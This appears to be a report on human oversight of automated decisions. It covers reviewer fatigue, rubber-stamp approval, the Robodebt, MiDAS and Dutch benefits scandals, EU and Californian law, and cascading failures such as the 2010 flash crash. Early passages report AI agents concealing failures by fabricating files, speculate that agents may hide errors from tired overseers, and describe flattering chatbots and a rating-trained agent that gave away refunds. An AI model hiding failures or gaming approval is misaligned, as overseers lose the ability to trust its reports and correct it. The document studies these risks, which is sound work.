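The first link has the best support. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and programmers who oversee agents report that the work numbs them. The second link is plausible because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents by measures such as how often users disapprove. But this doesn't show that developers train agents on tired people's approvals of commands.

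The evidence for the third link comes mainly from chatbots. Flattering models agree with users more often than other people would, and users prefer them to models that flatter less. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent learned from a high rating to give away refunds, which shows that ratings can lead an agent to behave badly, at least in a simulation. The idea that agents also adapt to the tiredness of the people who approve their work is a conjecture. For the fourth link, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues call the whole loop "potential".

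A simpler version could arise at the insurer through the monthly retraining. Suppose the 252 claims that the reviewers read each day contain 25 wrong decisions. If the reviewers catch 60 per cent, ten wrong decisions enter the training data marked as confirmed by a human expert. If tiredness reduces the catch rate to 5 per cent, the number rises to about 24. The model then learns to repeat those decisions with more confidence, and if the insurer targets its reviews at claims with uncertain scores, similar claims may no longer reach a reviewer.

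Mitchell and colleagues also consider agents that learn which failures their overseers are likely to detect. Researchers have observed agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating files. Agents might go further and conceal failures when their overseers are tired, but so far this is speculation.

Developers could weaken the loop by relying less on human approval, and many already use feedback from other AI systems. But this also removes a way for people to correct the agent. Mitchell and colleagues would keep human feedback and audit it against independent measures of how well people check. One way to measure this is to plant known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers.

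### Whether people will adapt

People may learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt they will have time to adapt because agents are improving so quickly. Overseeing an agent also differs from judging search results, they argue, because the user has to authorise actions, often in the middle of a plan with many steps. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weaker evidence because the study did not measure how well anyone oversees an agent.

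Adaptation probably depends most on whether people find out about their mistakes. Someone who trusts a bad search result often finds out the same day, and a programmer whose agent writes faulty code may too. Anthropic reports that users average 20 hours a week in Claude Code, which gives them many opportunities to learn. But truly dangerous commands are rare, so even these users get little practice in spotting them. The insurer's reviewers get even less feedback. Successful appeals are decided at least a month later, in another department, and patients who give up never appear in the data. A reviewer could confirm wrong refusals for years and grow more confident without learning of the mistakes.

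On a more hopeful reading of the Claude Code data, experienced users have found a better way to oversee the agent. Approving every command uses up attention on harmless ones, whereas someone who watches the whole task and interrupts when it goes wrong can save attention for the important steps. The rise in both automatic approval and interruptions fits this reading. But an agent that runs without approvals also gives users more occasions to interrupt it, and the figures do not show whether users stepped in at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

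This way of working also requires time to interrupt. A programmer can often stop the agent and restore an earlier version of a file. The insurer's reviewers could similarly watch refusal rates by hospital instead of reading single claims, but by the time a rate looks odd, the payment software has already sent the letters.

### When a human check makes decisions worse

More human review does not always improve decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. They describe three increasingly demanding ways in which it can be effective: a person can take over when the system fails, detect and override its errors, or combine with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people and AI together fell short of this last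 standard and did worse than the better of the two alone.

Anthropic's experiment from August 2026 is a newer example. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the automated check blocked 937, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. If either of them could block a command, the total would rise to 943. If the testers' decisions were final, it would fall to 143. The Swedish screening trial is more encouraging, since readers with AI support found more cancers than readers without it. But the trial did not test the AI system alone, so it doesn't show that readers with AI support did better than the AI would have done by itself.

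Whether a review reduces the number of errors depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of wrong decisions among those that the reviewer reads, *c* the share of these that she corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Her work reduces the total only if

*c* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*).

With *c* at 60 per cent and *p* at 1 per cent, as in the random sample, she can overturn at most about 0.6 per cent of the correct decisions without adding more errors than she removes. In the targeted sample, where *p* is 10 per cent, the limit is about 6.7 per cent. If the engineers improve the pipeline until *p* is 0.1 per cent, the limit for a random sample falls to about 0.06 per cent, or one correct decision in 1,700, and hardly anyone judges claims that accurately.

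The formula weights all errors equally, but a patient would not. A wrongly paid claim costs the insurer money, while a wrongly refused one may leave somebody without treatment. If the insurer lets its reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals, their mistakes will cost it some money but cannot take a payment away from a patient with a valid claim.

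## When human approval becomes a formality

Reviewers' power to overturn refusals protects patients only if the insurer's managers let them use it. The way the organisation has arranged her job may lead even a rested, skilled and sceptical reviewer to confirm a refusal she believes is wrong.

### Who signs and who decides

A person has *formal authority* over a decision if the rules give her the right to make it, and usually she also signs for it. *Effective authority* belongs to the person or system that determines the outcome in practice. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew much the same distinction in 1997, between formal and "real" authority in organisations. In their model, a manager who knows little about a project often approves whatever her better-informed subordinate proposes, because she would do worse by guessing. This is sensible as long as both want roughly the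 same thing. A reviewer with 12.6 seconds per claim is in the manager's position, but the pipeline whose proposals she approves may be optimising costs, which may not be her aim.

In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the European Union's own institutions, recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

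Varying a system's proposals is a better test of who has effective authority than counting how often reviewers override them, since the proposals they approved may have been right. For example, an insurer could show the same 100 borderline claims to two groups of reviewers, with each claim scored high for one group and low for the other. If the groups mostly reach the same decisions, the reviewers are deciding. If the decisions follow the score in 90 of the 100 claims, the system has most of the effective authority, even though reviewers sign the decisions.

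### How a pipeline sets the agenda

*Agenda control* is power over which options and facts reach the person who formally decides. The idea comes from the study of voting. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed that an authority can get voters to freely approve more spending than most of them want, if their only choices are its proposed budget and a fallback they like even less.

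Software can have the same power without anyone intending it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by company executive Tony Bader, describes recruiters, credit officers and buyers who approve a final choice after an AI system has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default. At the insurer, each of these steps can determine the outcome of a claim before a reviewer signs it.

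The six reviewers can read only 252 claims a day, so the pipeline's ranking determines which claims they see and which 11,748 are settled without them. If 400 claims reach the reviewers in a day and the software refuses any still unread that evening, 148 patients receive a refusal because of their place in the queue.

A summary limits what even a perfect reviewer can correct. Suppose 25 of the claims in the queue are wrongly marked for refusal, and each file contains a doctor's letter that would prove the claim valid. If the summaries mention the letter in ten cases and omit it in the other 15, a reviewer who reads only the summaries can correct at most ten of the errors.

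Defaults make one answer easier to give than another. A reviewer may be able to confirm a refusal with one click, while paying the claim requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature. The screen may also leave out the best option. If the only choices are "refuse" and "investigate for 60 days", a reviewer who would have paid half the bill may refuse the claim to spare the patient the wait.

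These problems don't make ranking or summarising illegitimate. Nobody could work through 12,000 claims in random order, and a human assistant who prepares files for a manager has agenda control too. But the manager can ask the assistant what he left out, while the reviewer can find out only if she has access to the original file and time to open it.

### Why organisations let approval lapse

Managers often judge reviewers by output. Suppose each reviewer at the insurer has a target of 42 claims a day, and the paperwork for an override takes 20 minutes. A careful reviewer who overturns an average of 2.5 refusals a day loses 50 minutes and finishes 37 claims. A colleague who overturns none meets the target, so the careful reviewer looks slower to managers.

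Overriding also carries a personal risk. If a reviewer pays a claim that later turns out to be invalid, the mistake has her name on it. If she confirms a wrong refusal, it comes to light only if the patient wins an appeal, and even then the model gave the same answer. Let a visible mistake cost her 10 points of reputation, and let one wrongly refused patient in 20 win an appeal. If *q* is her estimate of the probability that the claim is valid, overriding is better for her only when

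10 × (1 − *q*) < 10 × *q* / 20.

This holds when *q* is above about 0.95. A self-interested reviewer will therefore confirm refusals she thinks are 90 per cent likely to be wrong.

Managers can have an incentive to discourage staff from overriding an algorithm. The EDPS reports that between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the right to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm.

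Staff tend to follow their employer's interests even without such a ban. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they often put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If the insurer added people like these to its pipeline, they might simply apply the same priorities that the pipeline already applies.

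Reviewers also need access to the reasons for a decision. A reviewer cannot tell from a score of 0.74 whether the problem is a forged bill or a missing page. A short explanation may not help either. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, also cited by the EDPS, accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The underlying evidence probably helps a reviewer most. Outside experts can also struggle to get access. When the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, and Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements.

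An organisation that has dismissed its clerks can no longer do without the software. The insurer would need about 286 people to read 12,000 claims a day at ten minutes each, and it has six. Its managers have the formal authority to switch the pipeline off, but if they did, unread claims would pile up by more than 11,700 a day. The six who remain may also be losing their skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* illustrates this problem with a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them.

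Dependence on a supplier moves effective authority outside the organisation. If the insurer rents its scoring model under a contract that forbids inspection, its engineers cannot find out why refusals have risen or change the model. Managers who distrust it can switch supplier, but they would have to transfer years of records and retrain staff while still handling claims. The longer they wait, the more of their procedures depend on the supplier's product, and the less likely they are to act on a reviewer's complaint.

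### The moral crumple zone

When a decision turns out badly, people look for someone to blame, and the person who approved it is the easiest to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technical system and its makers.

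One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over within seconds in a confusing situation. Elish argues that public accounts focused more on their errors than on the design that had put them in that position.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The crumple zone can include people who are at fault, as she was, if their share of the blame is out of proportion to their control.

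In the insurer's case, a reviewer's signature seems to satisfy the tracing condition, under which an outcome must lead back to at least one responsible human. But the managers chose the limits, the output target and the length of the override form. Tracing a refusal only to the reviewer therefore misses most of the people who could have prevented it. The managers benefit from this arrangement, which gives them a reason to keep a reviewer whose work changes nothing.

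### Three public scandals

Official inquiries, courts and agencies have examined several cases in which government systems wrongly accused large numbers of people, and three are well documented.

| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud | More than 40,000 recognised parents |
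| Error rate | Every debt based only on averaging lacked a legal basis | 85% without human involvement, 44% with some | No reliable overall figure |
| Human review | Staff formally responsible, often no real check | None in almost two thirds of cases | Officials checked applications with high risk scores |
| What stopped it | A court case in 2019 | A lawsuit and public pressure in 2015 | Journalists, members of parliament and a court ruling in 2019 |

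#### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with the yearly income in their tax records. Where the two did not match, the scheme known as Robodebt divided the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for six months. Recipients had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

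The department had followed up roughly 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand, but by late 2016 it was sending about that many letters each week. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debts, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging could not establish how much. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the method in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that the debts had no lawful basis. The department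 did not appeal against these decisions, so no higher court considered the question and the scheme continued. The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

#### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants and their employers had reported. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could automatically receive a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants no longer used.

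The agency reviewed its own findings of fraud and published the results in 2017. The computer had made 40,195 of the findings alone, and 85 per cent of these were wrong. Another 22,589 had involved some human interaction, and 44 per cent of these were wrong. Human involvement may have helped, but the agency had not assigned cases at random, so those that reached a person may already have been different. Even if it did help, it was not much of a safeguard against false accusations, given how many of these findings were still wrong.

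Claimants and their supporters sued in federal court in April 2015, and later that year the agency stopped making fraud findings without human involvement. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle another suit.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and looked for fraud afterwards. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to give each application a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in this work, including as an input to the model. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information on why an application had scored highly.

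The model caused only part of the harm. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents had to repay a whole year's benefit if they had left even a small part of their own contribution unpaid, and the country's highest administrative court supported this reading until October 2019. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to hundreds of families at a time because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

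### Refusals in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal company records, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, which compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted diagnoses for the procedure. Doctors then signed off refusals in batches where the diagnosis was not on the list.

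Cigna confirms that it uses PxDx but called ProPublica's report misleading. It said the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and that nobody was denied care, because the check took place after treatment. Patients who sued in California in 2023 allege that the doctors signed without opening the files and that this broke state law. The 1.2-second figure comes from records that ProPublica obtained, and neither it nor the patients' allegations are court findings.

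If the figure is right, the doctors cannot have read the files. We still would not know how many refusals were wrong, because simply comparing codes may usually give the correct answer. But the decisions would have come from a lookup table, and the doctors would only have signed them.

### Lost control or bad policy

None of these systems resisted human control. In every case people chose the rules and could have changed them. Most of the systems were also simple. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, MiDAS applied rules about mismatches and missed deadlines, and PxDx compares codes. Only the Dutch risk model learned from data.

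There is a good case for treating Robodebt as bad policy carried out by computer. Senior officials had legal advice that questioned the method, and they could have stopped the letters at any time. Like the insurance managers who knowingly lower the refusal limit, these officials had control and used it badly.

But most of the people involved had little control. Front-line staff had targets to meet, and claimants had to disprove a calculation whose basis they often could not see. The people who oversaw the scheme also had less control than their formal powers suggest, because they received incomplete information. The royal commission found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017, so anyone who judged the scheme by the ombudsman's report was relying on a filtered account. Officials exercised the same agenda control that software can, with the same effect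 on those who formally decide.

Automation made the policy worse by removing the people who would otherwise have carried it out. Raising 20,000 unfounded debts a week by hand would have required a large workforce, many of whom would have noticed that the sums made no sense and asked questions. Because the scheme operated without most of their judgement, few of their doubts could slow it down.

The cases are thus weak evidence that machines escape their makers' control, and better evidence for the passive form of loss, in which people stop using control they formally still have. They show that this passive loss can happen with very crude software, but not whether more capable systems make it more likely.

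### What the law requires

European data protection law addresses the problem most directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

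The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company could try to escape it by having someone click "confirm" on every decision. Regulators do not accept this. As *The oversight paradox* summarises their position, the human must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. This is hard to enforce because an outsider who sees only the approval cannot tell whether the reviewer thought about the decision.

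In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of a gap in the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's ability to repay, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank would make the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, while SCHUFA would know but wouldn't have to explain it. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision.

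When the insurer's pipeline refuses a claim above the upper limit, Article 22 clearly applies. For claims that go to a reviewer, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests the score could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. But SCHUFA sold its score to another company, and it is less certain how the ruling applies to a score an insurer produces for its own staff. If the insurer rents its model, the situation is closer to the one in SCHUFA.

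The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the "Digital Omnibus", its package to simplify digital law. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that the proposal could make automation "necessary" simply because a company had built its service around it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then welcomed a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, that appeared to drop the change. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the preamble to a later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

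The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) and Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* outline several changes to the GDPR but mention none to Article 22. As of late November, negotiations were waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position, and the existing Article 22 remained in force.

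#### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

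These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to standards, guidance and national authorities not being ready in time. Society for Computers & Law reports that the AI part of the package was adopted on 29 June 2026, and The National Law Review reported in July that it had entered into force.

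Even then, the Act may not cover some of the systems described here. Its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but does not expressly include the refusal of claims.

#### California's law on dismissals

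On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, a human must corroborate the decision if an employer relies "primarily" on such a system. The law does not define "primarily". An employer may not use an output that the human reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

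The reviewer may check the decision against personnel files or witness interviews, or against the same data the system used. Relying on the same data could turn the check into a formality. If faulty software has recorded an employee as absent on the wrong days, a reviewer who looks only at those records will find that they support the dismissal.

The employer must also notify the employee in writing after a decision that relied primarily on such a system, and describe the data on request. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law. Earlier versions of the bill would also have let workers sue for damages. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring,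 promotion and independent contractors too.

Another law signed that day, AB 1979, prohibits hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgement of a licensed professional, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. As with dismissals, its effect will depend on how regulators distinguish professionals who exercise their own judgement from those who merely sign off on the AI's output.

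### Whether mandatory review can do harm

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems.

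Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a model that wrongly rejects one applicant in ten. The agency can avoid defending that error rate by saying that a human reviewer makes the final decision. But if the reviewer misses most of the errors, applicants are worse off than if the agency had not bought the model. When the errors are discovered, the agency can blame front-line staff for failing to catch them.

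A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions adds to this incentive, because adding a nominal reviewer may exempt a system. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar effect of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim human involvement.

The main reply to Green is that review is worth having even if reviewers miss most errors. It gives the affected person someone to talk to, who can look at a letter or payslip the software never considered, and it makes somebody answerable for the result. A law that abolished human review because reviewers were right only some of the time would badly serve a patient whose claim the pipeline refused. Michigan's figures also give the reply some support, since findings with human involvement were wrong about half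 as often as those without it.

The case for human review is strongest for appeals. Someone who hears an appeal starts from a complaint and usually has evidence that the system lacked, whereas a reviewer in the pipeline starts from a recommendation and a target. Australian tribunal members reached the right answer about Robodebt more than two years before the government did. But their rulings helped only the people who had appealed, and the department kept sending letters. An appeal protects other people only if the organisation has to act on the problems the appeal reveals.

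A reviewer who must answer for a decision she could not influence is in a moral crumple zone. The managers who chose the system would also have to answer for it, which is close to what Green wants.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution rather than remove people and let algorithms decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

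Green's procedure would take time and money, and would delay some useful systems. Public approval is also an imperfect safeguard. An elected government introduced Robodebt and presented it as a way to save money, and voters who want a crackdown on fraud may well approve a bad method. Still, the procedure would have required the Australian department to defend income averaging in public, with evidence, before it sent the first letter, and the 2014 legal advice would have been much harder to leave out.

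Green wrote about governments, but a private insurer has no electorate to ask. A regulator could take the public's place and demand the evidence before the pipeline refuses any claims. For instance, it could ask for the results of a test in which reviewers saw the same claims with different scores.

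## Fast, closely linked systems that cannot be stopped in time

Testing the insurer's reviewers would show whether they can catch wrong decisions they are given to review. But harm can also arise from how two systems interact, which no reviewer is checking.

Suppose a hospital's billing software resubmits every refused bill as two smaller ones, because insurers often refuse a whole bill over one disputed item. The insurer's fraud filter refuses bills from any hospital that suddenly sends many small ones, because fraudsters do this too. At nine one morning the filter refuses 100 bills. If it keeps refusing the new bills and each round takes an hour, the hospital sends 200 bills at ten, 400 at eleven and 25,600 at five in the afternoon, more than twice the insurer's normal daily total. The six reviewers could correctly judge every bill they read and still miss the problem, because both programs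 work as designed and the fault lies in how they interact.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents of this kind "normal" in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He meant that the way some systems are built makes such accidents inevitable, even if they are rare.

Such systems combine *complex interaction* with *tight coupling*, and Perrow expected normal accidents where both are present. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. In tight coupling, steps follow one another quickly and without slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex, but a mix-up over a course can usually wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators know what will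 happen if they open a gate.

Perrow doubted that better management could prevent these accidents. Complex interaction requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling requires central command and rehearsed responses, and he thought no organisation could provide both. Extra safety devices may not help either, since each adds a part that can interact with the rest. He recommended simplifying systems and building in slack. He would abandon systems that people could do without and whose accidents could be catastrophic, including, in his view, nuclear power.

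The engineer Nancy Leveson gives a rival account in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and later work. She argues that accidents happen when the controls on a whole system, including design, procedures, training and law, fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits. A human or automated controller needs a model of the system's present state, and a sensible command can be dangerous if that model is out of date. Leveson also separates safety from reliability, because a system can fail without any part breaking. Investigators think this happened to the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, when its software interpreted the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines, causing it to crash.

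At the insurer, Perrow's remedy would be to loosen the link between the two programs, for example by letting them exchange bills only once a day. The number of bills would still double with every round, but the same growth would take eight days instead of eight hours. Leveson's approach would be to find and enforce the missing limit, perhaps a rule that a hospital can resubmit a bill only once. That would end the loop, but only if somebody had foreseen it, whereas a delay also gives people time to deal with loops that nobody foresaw.

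Both theories are hard to refute, because after almost any accident an investigator can find some complexity and coupling, and can also name a control that would have prevented it. The theories are more useful for choosing between remedies than for predicting which system will fail.

### The timing condition

People keep control of a system only if

*D* + *U* + *A* < *H*

where *D* is the time they need to detect that something is wrong, *U* the time to understand it, *A* the time to act, and *H* the time until the harm becomes irreversible. *D* and *H* both count from the start of the fault, while *U* and *A* each begin when the step before has ended.

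*H* differs between the people affected. The insurer can correct a wrong refusal months later at little cost to itself, but a patient who needs a drug tonight has only hours. *U* does not always have to fit within *H*. If the insurer can safely suspend all refusals from one hospital, its staff can do so first and look for the cause afterwards. If they have to find the cause before they can act, the whole sum has to fit within *H*.

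### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and a blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces their summary. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

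| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who buy and resell by computer within moments, sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the price falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more, and the price falls by another 1.7 per cent |
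| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |

The fund's program had one rule, which was to aim to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". When high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared. In a simplified calculation, if every contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within a minute, the program responds by selling another 0.09 × *k* contracts for each one sold. Once *k* exceeds about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and selling accelerates without any new reason to sell.

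No part of this loop had broken down. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and that the disruption reached other markets within minutes.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 spread partly because of safeguards. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible on its own, but together they removed buyers from a market that stayed open. Some orders could then be filled only at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to be used, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000.

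The pause at the Chicago exchange worked differently because it stopped buyers and sellers together. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the five seconds, but no order could be carried out. Buyers returned, and slides from the SEC (2010) date the rebound to this pause. A single event cannot prove that prices would have kept falling without it. Still, breaking the loop apparently mattered more than stopping the fund's program, which had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 or so while prices were rising.

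The last fall took only 15 seconds, too little time for anyone to understand and stop it. The exchange met the timing condition by acting automatically, without diagnosing the cause. The authorities later lengthened *H* as well, when the exchanges agreed with the industry's own regulator to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40 p.m. An investor who had sold at half price was still left with the loss, because that price was only 50 per cent away.

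### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's routing software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its on-switch. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

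Knight's systems began sending e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" at about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. Staff received 97 of these messages but did not act on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally did not read them. When trading began, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders after the customers had received all their shares. Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second.

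Knight's senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up in one account at the market opening, but they took much longer to understand why. The account collected positions from several sources, and the monitoring screen ran late and did not display the limits. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic stop enforced it. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales. If these had grown at a steady rate, their total would have passed the limit within the first second.

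The engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight stopped sending the orders after about 45 minutes, though the SEC did not explain how in its findings. The firm had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the system immediately would not have required understanding Power Peg, and each minute of delay cost an average of about $10 million.

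Leveson's account fits this case better than Perrow's. The SEC names simple controls that could have prevented the loss, such as having a second person check the copying, and criticises Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Perrow could reply that nobody would have guessed how an abandoned function, a moved counter and a reused switch would combine, but Knight had received a warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data, and it responded with changes designed to prevent that exact problem.

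### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Redundancy, which engineers add to make systems safer, helped cause an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region.

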